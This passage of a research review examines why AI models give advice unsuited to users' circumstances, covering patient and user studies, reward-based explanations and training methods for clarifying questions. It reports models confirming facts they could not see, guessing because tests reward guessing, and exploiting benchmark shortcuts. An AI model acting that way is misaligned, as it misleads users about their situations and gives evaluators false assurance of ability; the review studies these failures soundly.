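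The patients asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed an answer. Answering 67 of these (41.9%) required knowing both the correct procedure and something about the patient's situation, such as what they were holding, how the dressing looked or what they had already done.

The researchers then gave seven language models the text of the questions and the conversation so far. The models could not see the patients, but they often answered as if they could. When a patient asked, "This is Vaseline, right?", Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed that it appeared to be and told the patient to open the packet. An expert with the same information replied that the Vaseline was in a labelled packet, which let the patient check.

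More medical information helped only partly. With just the conversation and basic instructions, the models made at least one error in 68% of replies on average. Adding the full procedure reduced this to 63%, and adding a handout on aftercare reduced it to 55%. However, the full procedure made six of the seven models more likely to move patients on too early. In one case, a patient who was washing their hands asked, "Do I do it?" Without the procedure, GPT-4o told them to wash their hands, but with it, the model also described the next step, although the patient had not finished washing.

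Bali and colleagues later told six models, three of them newer, not to assume anything they could not see, and to offer a description or ask a question instead. They still made errors in 47.5% of replies on average.

Not all of these errors involved the patient's situation. Even with all the information provided, incorrect medical or procedural advice was the largest category of error for six of the original seven models. In roughly a third of the errors, the model assumed a fact it had not seen or moved on too early. The models rarely ignored facts already established in the conversation. This differs from the case of the frail 80-year-old, where the relevant fact was in the record. However, a short conversation about a dressing is much easier to track than a long medical history.

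The error categories are also uncertain, because GPT-4o assigned them and the researchers checked only whether people agreed that a reply contained an error, not which kind. The wound was not real, so nobody had to ask about pain, bleeding or infection. A system with a camera might also have identified the Vaseline.

A test for elicitation that gave credit only for asking questions would have scored the experts badly. They asked the patient for clarification in only four of the 171 cases. In 36 they described the object so that the patient could identify it, and in five they gave a rule the patient could apply, such as that the dressing should cover the whole wound.

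### What users are thinking

The patients who held up a packet at least made it clear what they wanted to know, but a user's message often reveals little of what they want or why. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 AI models about tasks they chose themselves. During the conversation, the users wrote 10,174 notes on why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. The models never saw these notes.

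The researchers then asked three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to infer the notes from the conversations. Another AI model graded how closely each guess matched the user's note on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions.

In one conversation, a learner asked how to start a motorcycle and what the switches do, then asked whether "it" was a must for a rider's licence. GPT-5.4 inferred that the learner wanted to know whether the licence test covered the switches. But the learner was worried about being arrested and about having an accident while learning alone. An adviser who understood this could have talked about the law and about lessons.

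The models both overestimated and underestimated users' satisfaction. A user who asked for a three-day exercise plan was annoyed to also receive nutrition advice and other tips, but Gemini inferred satisfaction. Another user was delighted with a suggested meal and mentioned having no microwave, which GPT-5.4 took as a sign of partial dissatisfaction.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do with the same conversations. Several reasons can fit the same message, and nobody could reliably deduce which one a user had in mind. A wrong guess also need not lead to a bad reply, since 72.2% of the users' recorded reactions were positive. Many of the notes concern goals or style preferences, and only 13.1% of the reasons were mainly about context and constraints, the category closest to the user's circumstances.

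The notes did help the models with a related task, predicting the user's next message. The average similarity to the real message rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100, so the models could make some use of what users were thinking once they had been told. A simulated user cannot provide this kind of evidence, because its "private thoughts" would also come from a language model.

### Whether reasoning made a difference

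The studies of real users do not isolate the effect of reasoning. None of the three models in Bean and colleagues' trial was a reasoning model. Bali and colleagues compared different amounts of information, and Jin and colleagues compared models from different companies, but neither compared the same model with and without reasoning.

Normand and colleagues came closest, by running gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. Its automatic score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.426 at low effort, 0.459 at medium and 0.435 at high. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. At high effort the model found 62% of the known problems, up from 48% at low effort, but 62% of the problems it reported were real, down from 68%.

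Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the list of correct answers came from the clinician's review of the medium-effort output. A valid problem that appeared only at another level could have counted as a mistake. All three levels also involve some reasoning. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has no reasoning mode, scored only 0.196, but it is smaller and comes from a different developer.

Bean and colleagues expect newer models, including reasoning models, to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. They would need to record the model's questions, its suggestions and the user's decision separately, because reasoning might improve the suggestions without helping users choose between them.

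## Explanations for the gap

Studies of real users show that models sometimes give advice that does not suit the user, but rarely show why. To test an explanation, researchers have to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. They have done this for some proposed causes, though mostly with incomplete mathematics or trivia questions rather than requests for advice.

### A reward that leaves out the user

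The training data for RLVR are pairs of questions and correct answers, as *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) sets out. If q is the question and y is the model's reply, the reward has the form

reward(q, y)

*ReLaX* (2025) counts it as an advantage that an automatic check is objective and so avoids the subjective biases of human ratings. But the value of advice also depends on the circumstances of the person who asked. If c stands for those circumstances, the value has the form

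value(q, c, y)

When two replies earn the same reward, training favours neither, even if one would cause some users to lose their homes. This applies only when c is missing from the question or the check does not depend on it.

Some invented numbers show how this could discourage questions. Suppose 80% of the people who ask which debt to pay first have no rent arrears and 20% have some. The standard advice, to clear the credit card first, is worth +10 to people without arrears and −30 to people with them. Asking about arrears leads to advice worth +10 and +5 respectively, minus 1 for each user's time and effort.

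| Reply | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Score from a grader that ignores the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice at once | 10 | −30 | 2 | 10 |
| Question, then advice | 10 − 1 = 9 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 8 | 0 |

The grader compares the model's first reply with the standard answer, so it gives 10 for the standard advice and 0 for a question. Training on those scores would make the model less likely to ask, although asking is worth four times as much to the average user as giving the standard advice.

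*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that tests reward guessing when they mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for expressing doubt or asking for clarification. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while asking for clarification scores 0. A model that maximises its score should therefore always guess. The paper found that the vast majority of popular tests mark answers this way.

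### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before acting the "value of information". In the debt example, the tenant's answer raises the average value from 2 to 9, so the information is worth 7, and asking for it subtracts 1. If p is the share of tenants behind with their rent, asking gives an average of 9 − 5p and the standard advice gives 10 − 40p. Asking is better when p is above 1/35, so a good adviser should ask even if only one tenant in 30 is behind.

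*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* turns this into a rule for AI assistants. If b is what the assistant currently believes about the user's wishes and b′ is what it would believe after an answer, then

V_ask(b) = E[V_act(b′)] − cost

where V_act is the value of acting on a given set of beliefs, E is the average over the answers the user might give, and the cost covers both the question and the answer. The assistant should ask only if V_ask(b) is greater than V_act(b).

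Clarifying questions are less useful when the user can easily correct a bad answer. Someone asking for a recipe may often be able to do so, but a tenant who needs advice on which bills to prioritize probably doesn't know enough to object that rent should come first. The questions also have to be good. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions, partly because the answers added irrelevant information. A model that rarely asks is therefore making a mistake only when it could ask a good question and the answer could change its advice.

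### Models before and after reasoning training

If the reward discourages questions, training on complete problems should make models less willing to say that something is missing, and rewarding them for saying so should make them more willing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested both predictions in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if necessary, but refusing to answer a solvable problem earned no reward.

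All four models became less likely to refuse unanswerable problems after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only the reply "I don't know" to those. After this training, the same model refused 85%. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after the standard training.

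This is the best evidence for the reward explanation, because the researchers changed which replies earned a reward and the models' behaviour changed too. It also shows that reinforcement learning alone does not make a model overconfident. However, the smallest of the four models hardly learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Shi and colleagues also report that refusals rose from 9% to 99% on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and take this as a sign that the models had learned to reason about uncertainty. But they did not test answerable factual questions, so refusals may have risen on those too. Saying "I don't know" would also help the tenant less than asking about the rent.

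*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of questions. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, often because a fact is missing. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog, when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is not given. A model got credit for expressing doubt, pointing out the gap or giving only a partial answer. Two reasoning models did this 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. Scores were close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions designed to test whether models seek missing information about a patient.

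Those two reasoning models had learned by imitating examples of long reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR. To isolate it, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The RLVR stage made the model less likely to withhold an answer. But on questions with missing context, which most resemble the tenant's, the tendency to withhold fell most at an earlier stage, when the model learned to follow instructions by imitating example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that few of those examples had missing context.

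The RLVR reward therefore cannot be the only cause. Both drops could have a broader cause, which is that at each stage the right response to nearly all the training questions was to answer immediately. This is an inference, because nobody reran the earlier stage with more incomplete questions.

### Ratings of single replies

Developers also train models on human preferences. Typically, a rater reads a conversation and ranks several possible next replies, and the model learns to produce the kind that raters prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this favours complete answers based on guesses over clarifying questions, because raters can't easily tell how useful a question is without seeing what follows it.

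One study tested rating a model's reply by how the rest of the conversation went. A simulated user answered the model's question, the model gave its final answer, and the user then judged whether it was the answer they wanted. If asking first and answering immediately did equally well, the direct answer was rated higher, so unnecessary questions earned no reward. In three small models, this training improved a combined measure of correctness and coverage by 4 to 5% over training on single replies. It also made the models about 3% more accurate at judging when to ask.

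The result supports the explanation, but the effect was small, and the experiment used short, ambiguous factual questions. The users were simulated, so the experiment also doesn't show that human raters undervalue clarifying questions.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared messages from real conversations with messages GPT-3.5 wrote in place of the person giving support, teaching or persuading. In the emotional support conversations, the people giving support asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 10.8%. They asked for clarification in 3.1% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. GPT-3.5 is not a reasoning model, so at least part of the gap existed before developers began training models to reason.

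Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training makes the problem worse, but their emotional support results are mixed. A version of the Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20.0% of messages before preference training and 16.0% after, while its requests for clarification rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The margins of error overlap in both cases.

### Preferences averaged over strangers

Ratings may also hide the needs of a minority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves its replies for most users and badly harms those who need the money.

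The reason is that comparisons record which reply each rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when relevant facts about the raters are missing from the data, standard preference training ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here n is the number of possible replies and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer reply a to reply b. A reply counts as tied with itself, so p(a, a) is one half.

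Suppose the choice is between the standard debt advice and a longer reply that also covers rent arrears. The standard advice is again worth +10 to the 80% of tenants who aren't in arrears and −30 to the 20% who are. The longer reply is worth +9 and +5. If each tenant chooses the reply that is better for them, the standard advice wins 80% of comparisons. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65 and the longer reply's is 0.35, so training favours the standard advice, even though its average value is 2 and the longer reply's is 8.2. The counts would be the same if the standard advice were worth −300 to tenants in arrears instead of −30.

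The proof shows that training can fail in this way, but not that this failure is why current chatbots neglect people's circumstances. Raters often judge replies to other people's questions, and a conscientious rater might prefer the longer reply for everyone. The explanation also covers only facts that the model cannot see. If the tenant mentions the arrears, raters can consider them when comparing replies. The explanation therefore cannot account for cases like the 80-year-old in the NHS study, whose frailty was in the record.

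### Reasoning instead of asking

A model that notices that a fact is missing may try to fill it in by reasoning instead of asking for it. Huang and colleagues found this in roughly three-quarters of the cases where DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 failed to ask. When R1 was instructed to ask if necessary, its reasoning was about 0.6 times as long as on a complete problem if it asked, and 2.1 times as long if it did not. Without the instruction, its reasoning was more than twice as long whether or not it asked.

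If reasoning takes the place of asking, more reasoning should mean fewer questions. Several comparisons of the same model at different reasoning settings support this. *Rational Clarification* found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and that other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. On ambiguous programming tasks, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with thinking on than with it off. Thinking could improve the code, apparently by helping after the model had settled on one interpretation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that letting the reasoning model s1.1 think longer made it more accurate on solvable problems, but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining to answer when a fact was missing. Their results for o1 were mixed.

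Training models to ask better questions can also shorten their reasoning. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports that, in a study with human participants, a model trained to ask useful questions wrote about 1,550 fewer reasoning tokens per round and about 130 more tokens that the user could see. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding models for efficient reasoning makes them better at abstaining when a task is underspecified.

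But not all reasoning models ask too little. In the long tasks of *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. The tendency to reason instead of asking is therefore well documented only in some models, and it probably comes from their training. Training on textbook problems rewards a model for working everything out from the text, which is the wrong approach to a question about someone's rent.

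### Prominent facts and narrow methods

The explanations so far mostly concern missing facts. Two others, both still conjectures, concern why a model might have the facts but misuse them.

Ross and Lo connect heuristic collapse with "shortcut learning", in which a model relies on a prominent feature instead of the deeper reasoning a task requires. This would explain why risk tolerance dominated some models' investment advice. However, they varied the clients' risk tolerance but not its prominence in the profile. The models may have relied on risk tolerance because books and websites about investing present it as central. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by moving risk tolerance to a less noticeable place in the profile, or by describing how the client behaved in the last market crash instead of stating the client's attitude to risk. If shortcut learning is the cause, the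 advice should then depend less on risk tolerance.

The other explanation is a conjecture by Li and colleagues that reinforcement learning on mathematics narrows the range of methods a model uses to solve problems. For example, a model that has learned to solve a problem only with calculus may get it wrong when a beginner needs an explanation without calculus. In PrefDisco, tailoring answers to the user lowered models' accuracy by 12.1% on a set of competition math problems but raised it by 5.4% on a test of common sense.

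This idea has some background support. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues suggesting that RLVR mainly activates abilities a model already has, instead of adding much new knowledge. Such training could strengthen some methods at the expense of others, but that work did not test this. Any long list of instructions might also make a model worse at a hard calculation. A proper test would give the same model the same preferences before and after RLVR, with a control condition where the extra instructions are unrelated to the user. Even if the conjecture is right, it explains mistakes in tailored explanations better than it explains a failure to ask about rent.

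### Whether models form a picture of the user

Weak social inference might also lead to advice that doesn't fit the person, though models' results on theory-of-mind tests suggest a narrower problem. Models can often identify what a person knows when asked directly, but then fail to use that information when predicting what the person will do. Researchers have not yet shown that this failure causes bad advice. They could check by measuring both the failure and the quality of advice in the same models.

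Studying a model's internal activity might show whether it represents its user. Interpretability researchers often do this with a "probe", a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from that activity. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) used probes for 13 user attributes in three open models and found that a compressed summary of the internal activity kept nearly all the information the probes could read.

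But a probe may succeed by detecting only the user's choice of words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined 2024 work by a different team, also led by a researcher named Chen, whose probes read users' age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat-13B with 94% to 98% accuracy. A method using only short sequences of words and letters, with no language model, scored 91% to 98%. The model may still represent its users, but the accuracy of those probes is not enough to show that it does.

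*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found something similar with written profiles of people's tastes. One model's internal activity formed clear groups, but these reflected the wording of the profiles rather than what people liked. A probe for each person's favourite genre was right 44.9% of the time, less often than always guessing the most common genre (53.0%).

A probe also cannot show whether the model uses the information. Experimenters can test this by "steering" the model, which means taking the average difference in its internal activity between two kinds of user, adding that difference to its activity, and checking whether its replies change. To explain bad advice, they would need to do this for a circumstance such as rent arrears. If steering changed the advice but stating the arrears in the prompt did not, the model would be failing to register the fact.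 If neither changed the advice, the fault would be in how the model uses the fact.

### How far the human explanations carry over

**Automatic skill.** Skilled people may neglect the basics because they no longer have to think about them. Reinforcement learning might have a similar effect, since it makes a practised response more likely. But if the skill were automatic, the adviser should fail to notice that information is missing. When DeepSeek-R1 failed to ask for a missing fact, it usually tried to fill in the fact itself during its reasoning, so it had often noticed that something was missing, though it recognised a need to ask in less than a quarter of those cases. When the goal was missing, it usually just invented one, which looks more automatic. Nobody knows whether doctors who pass over a red flag have noticed it, so the only similarity established so far is in behaviour.

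**Insufficient adjustment** means that people start from their own view and stop correcting it too early. If this explains the gap, more thought should help. When models already had the user's profile, extra reasoning about the user helped several of them refuse requests that were dangerous for that person. But when a fact was missing, longer reasoning often made models less likely to ask for it or to hold back an answer. Insufficient adjustment might therefore describe how some models weigh the facts they have, but it poorly explains why they don't ask for missing ones.

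Incentives offer the closest parallel between human experts and AI models. Rewarding a model in training is like judging a doctor's work, because in both cases whoever checks the work cannot see the fact that makes it wrong. The higher dose of an expensive inhaler looks correct in the medical record, and the standard debt advice looks correct to a grader that ignores the tenant. Commission is the wrong comparison because it gives an adviser a reason to recommend a particular fund at the time of the advice, whereas a model's reward shapes its habits during training and is absent when it answers a user.

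Changing what gets checked has improved both clinicians and models. Feedback led clinicians in the Veterans Affairs programme to address more of their patients' circumstances, and Shi and colleagues' reward for "I don't know" led models to refuse more unanswerable problems. The measures are too different to compare the sizes of these effects, and the two remedies may have worked differently. Feedback can remind doctors of something they already care about, while training with a reward directly changes a model's parameters. The Veterans Affairs programme did not change clinicians' pay, so its success is not evidence that incentives had caused their errors.

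## Prompting and training methods that have been tried

A model that says "I don't know" when a fact is missing is safer than one that guesses, but the tenant with rent arrears needs a model that asks for the fact and then uses it. Researchers have mostly worked on asking and using separately, and a smaller group has tried to improve models' theory of mind. Work on asking mostly trains a model with a simulated user, while work on using facts mostly changes only the prompt.

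The easiest way to get a model to ask more questions is to tell it to. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model this instruction and had it solve hard maths problems for a simulated user. Its accuracy rose only from 11.0% to 12.5%. When real people used the instructed model to help them write documents, one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Judging by the published time savings, they took about 6% longer than people using a model without the instruction.

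### Teaching a model to ask while it reasons

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters to interrupt its own reasoning and put questions to the user. They began by showing it examples. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written, split it into steps, and measured how unsure the model had been at each step s:

U(s) = −(1/n) Σ log p(z_i)

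Here n is the number of tokens in the step and p(z_i) is the probability the model gave to token z_i before writing it. At the steps with the highest U, GPT-4o-mini inserted a question and an invented reply from the user. The small model then learned to imitate 4,000 of these examples.

At this stage, the training lowered accuracy from 15.2% to 9.7% on maths problems where the user's opening message was vague. In one example, the user wanted the largest value of x − y "given some equation". The model had learned to ask for the equation, but when the user supplied it, the model didn't use it and instead tried to guess from the original wording which equation the user had meant.

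The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which repeats the following loop:

1. **Data.** The researchers take a complete problem and hide it from the model.
2. **Simulated user.** Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, sees the whole problem and opens with a vague request. It then answers the trained model's questions in line with the hidden problem. The model produces eight such conversations for each problem.
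3. **Reward.** A program checks the final answer, and an AI judge rates how helpful the questions were.
4. **Update.** Training makes the model's words more likely if they come from conversations that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely if they come from those that scored below it. The update ignores the simulated user's words, so the model does not learn to write the replies itself.

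If the basic score for a correct answer is 1, the reward is

R = C · (1 + A · E · H)

C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A is 1 if the model asked anything and 0 otherwise. H is the judge's rating of the questions, from 0 to 1. E measures efficiency and equals (N − n)/(N − 1), where n is the number of questions and N is the maximum, which was 5. A correct answer with no questions earns 1. A correct answer after one question rated 0.8 earns 1.8, and after three such questions it earns 1.4.

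This reward depends on the final answer, not the first reply, so a question that leads to a correct answer can increase it.

Accuracy on the maths problems rose to 32.7%. The best competing method scored 22.9%, but it used a different model. A version that went through the same stages but answered its own questions is a fairer comparison, and it scored 20.8%. The user's replies therefore added about 12 percentage points. They made almost no difference in document editing, where the two versions scored 41.4 and 41.1 for similarity to the target text.

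The trained model averaged about 1.8 exchanges with the user per maths problem and wrote less than half as many tokens as the original model, so asking the user questions replaced some of its reasoning.

One weakness of this reward is that a question can never lower the reward for a correct answer, because E and H are never negative. An unnecessary question even earns a bonus if the judge rates it as slightly helpful. The number of exchanges rose to 2.6 when Chen and colleagues removed the efficiency term. When they removed the helpfulness term instead, the model asked less and its accuracy fell to 25.1%.

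### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM judges a reply by what follows it. A simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply earns the average score of the conversations that result:

reward(m) = E[success − length + engagement]

Here m is the reply and E is the average over possible continuations. Success is how well the user's task turned out, length is a penalty for the amount of text, and engagement is a rating from an AI judge.

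In one published example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the code immediately, with extra steps the user did not want, and the other first asks about the user's requirements. A judge of single replies preferred the code because it looked more complete. A test of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Looking two or three turns ahead strongly favoured the question. This supports the explanation that rating single replies makes questions look less useful than they are.

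Training produced a consistent gain, but the model still solved only 16.5% of the maths problems, four percentage points more than the version that was just instructed to ask.

Zhang and colleagues also score later turns, but they simulate several users who mean different things by the same question and prefer the reply that leads to the right answer for the most users. In the debt example, the standard advice suits 80% of tenants, while asking about arrears leads to suitable advice for everyone. This method would therefore favour asking, whereas a vote between replies favoured the standard advice. The researchers tested it only on short factual questions, some of them ambiguous, and found the small gains already described.

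Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, reward a model directly for the questions it asks. They generated 25,000 conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants, in which the customer's request was ambiguous, and had an AI judge score each question for qualities such as relevance and clarity. After training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters completed 46.2% of tasks for a simulated customer, up from 25.6%. Conversations also fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, presumably because an early question can prevent a failed booking.

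This reward may not be essential. Training the same model to prefer successful conversations that included questions over failed ones that did not gave 45.7%, which is within the margin of error. Training it only to imitate good conversations gave 28.8%. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the training and test conversations from the same source and did not penalise unnecessary questions.

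### The cost in extra questions

Two of these methods have results on the same test of when to ask for clarification. The test contains both ambiguous and clear questions about a text, and neither model was trained on it.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |
| Reasoning While Asking | 49% | 29% |

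Training a model to ask clarifying questions carries over to new material. CollabLLM trained the Llama model in the table on programming tasks. But the trained models still failed to ask for clarification on about half of the ambiguous questions, and asked for it on more than a quarter of the clear ones.

Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how often users leave something out. If half of all requests were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask roughly two extra useful questions for every extra unnecessary one, compared with Llama. If only a tenth were ambiguous, it would ask more than four extra unnecessary questions for every extra useful one. That could still be acceptable for debt advice, where asking about arrears is worthwhile even if only one tenant in 30 has them, but it would annoy someone who wants a recipe.

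### Finding a fact without asking the user

An adviser can sometimes look up a missing fact. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose which fact to look for next. During training, a search program answered the model's questions. The researchers stopped each run partway through, tried eight alternative questions from there, and let each version continue to the end. The model learned to prefer the question that led to more of the evidence the task required.

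On the test with the longest chains of facts, the trained model found 89.5% of the required evidence, compared with 78.3% for the same model with only a prompt and the same number of questions. When the models could decide when to stop, the trained one asked 4.2 questions on average and the prompted one asked 5.9. However, the extra evidence did not clearly improve the final answers, so finding a fact again did not guarantee that the model used it well.

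Levy and colleagues then put the model into a simulated shop without training it further. In one task, a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 but remembers neither the order number nor the email address. The prompted version asked for these details 16 times and never changed the order. The trained version used the customer's name and postcode to find the account, then found the order and the boots in it. Overall, training more than doubled the share of shop tasks completed.

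This approach would suit an adviser with access to good records. In the NHS study, a model that could search hospital prescriptions might have found the missing insulin. The approach would help less with rent arrears, because a debt adviser usually has no database of what tenants owe their landlords.

### Reading the profile as a separate step

When the facts are already available, the task is to get the model to use them. *PA-CoT* (Garmashov, Kulin and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for doing this in nutrition advice, much like the two-prompt approach in U-SafeBench. In the first call, the model reads the user's profile and lists the points that the advice must address. In the second, it writes the advice given that list, and in the third, it checks the advice for danger. The full design also includes a step that asks for missing facts, but the researchers did not test it.

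They tested it on 200 questions from medical forums, with profiles covering things like age, weight, goals and food intolerances. This makes it the only method here that its developers tested mainly on users' circumstances. All the methods used GPT-4o mini and received both the question and the profile. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Method | Use of the profile | Safety | Agreement with a reference answer |
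|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 2.34 | 3.83 | 3.56 |
| Chain of thought | 4.45 | 4.10 | 3.63 |
| Repeated self-revision | 4.39 | 4.52 | 3.90 |
| PA-CoT | 4.71 | 4.68 | 3.76 |

Garmashov and colleagues credit the separate reading step with the improvement in personalisation. But ordinary chain of thought achieved about nine-tenths of PA-CoT's gain over no special prompt, so the separate step adds little. They also say that the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap, although their figures show a small gap (4.33 to 4.57 for chain of thought and 4.61 to 4.81 for PA-CoT). The better safety score may come from the safety check.

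The scores for using the profile are also weak evidence of whether the advice was right. The judge gave credit for drawing on the profile, and the methods differed too little in their agreement with the reference answers to rank them on it. Another model extracted each profile from the user's own question, so the profiles contained nothing the user had left out.

In one example, a 16-year-old asks about losing weight. At the step for missing facts, the system would have asked for height, activity level and daily calories. A fixed form can remind an adviser to ask only about what its designers thought of, and the researchers' profile fields do not include a history of eating disorders. Even the full system might therefore not have asked about that history, which is the most important question for a teenager like the one recovering from anorexia.

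### Learning from what a user chose or wrote before

Two other methods draw on a user's past behaviour. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used LaMP, a set of tests in which a model sees examples of what someone chose or wrote before. The model then has to do tasks such as predicting that person's rating of a product or writing a headline in their style. These tests cover preferences and past writing, but not the person's circumstances.

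The researchers compared ordinary models with versions that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text. Counting which version did better on each of the seven tasks, when each had four examples from the user, gives this result:

| Models compared | Ordinary version better | Reasoning version better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 1 | 0 |
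| Qwen, 7 billion | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that reasoning models do not consistently do better and make poor use of examples from the user. That fits the results for the smaller models, but among the larger ones the reasoning versions usually did better. Many of the differences are small, so counting which version did better shows only that the reasoning versions' disadvantage does not hold across all models.

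One remedy, R2P, needs no training. It gives the model a reasoning template that includes a step for working out what the user is like. If the model skips that step, the system adds the words "Wait, let me analyze the user profile" and has it continue. Finally, the model writes two candidate answers and combines them.

With four examples from each user, R2P improved the reasoning version of Llama on all six tasks tested. For example, accuracy at identifying which paper a researcher would cite rose from 71.2% to 74.3%. But the ordinary Llama model scored 76.0% on that task without R2P, and it still did better on four of the six tasks. R2P therefore recovers some of the accuracy lost in the reasoning version, but this doesn't show that reasoning helps. R2P's template shortens the reasoning in each answer, but generating several answers can increase the total computation.

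*RPM* describes a related method for models whose parameters the developer cannot change. The method finds patterns in a user's past behaviour, turns them into written reasons, and shows the model examples of that reasoning. On four tasks, it did better than methods that only match the user's past responses, but these tasks too concerned preferences.

### Training on theory of mind

RLVR is easy to apply to theory-of-mind tests because each question has a known answer. Two studies used it to train the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and reached opposite conclusions. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) found that the model improved greatly on the tests used in training but hardly at all on new ones. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that the improvement could carry over to new tests.

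| Study | Trained on | Score on that test, before and after | New test | Score on the new test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | HiToM | 44% → 83% | OpenToM | 59% → 60% |
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM | 27% → 92% | OpenToM | 59% → 60% |
| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM | 58% → 85% | OpenToM | 59% → 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | 62% → 94% | HiToM | 44% → 35% |
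| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | 46% → 89% | ToMATO | 68% → 70% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | 46% → 89% | ExploreToM | 62% → 71% |

The training data explain most of the difference. Zhong and colleagues searched eight popular tests for shortcuts, meaning simple rules that give the right answer without any reasoning about minds. They found shortcuts in four, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. If a HiToM question is about where Ann thinks Ben thinks the beans are, the answer is nearly always where they were when Ann left the room, whatever Ben saw. That rule gives the right answer to 95% of the questions, and to 99% of the most deeply nested ones.

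The model in Sarangi and Salam's study probably learned such a rule. After training on questions with up to three layers of belief, it scored 73% on those with one layer and 94% on those with four, which it had not been trained on. A model that was keeping track of beliefs should score lower on four layers than on one.

Zhong and colleagues' own run on ExploreToM supports this explanation. With shortcut-prone data, their training method also produced high scores on the practised test and lower scores on a new one. With cleaner data, it produced a model whose accuracy fell by 8 points when they changed a story slightly so that the right answer reversed, compared with 17 points for a model trained on the correct answers alone. Writing out the reasoning also helped, since reinforcement learning gave 89% on OpenToM with it and 79% without it.

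Even so, the improvement on new tests is modest. It was three points on ToMATO and nine on ExploreToM, but ExploreToM is one of the tests with shortcuts. Both studies trained the model on direct questions about what a character believes or feels. Models often answer such questions correctly and then fail to use the answer, and neither study checked whether the training led to better advice.

### Whether the simulated users behave like people

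All the methods that train a model to ask questions have the same weakness. The simulated user knows the missing fact, recognises it when the model asks, and supplies it willingly. A real tenant asked about debts may be too ashamed to mention rent arrears, or may not think of them as a debt.

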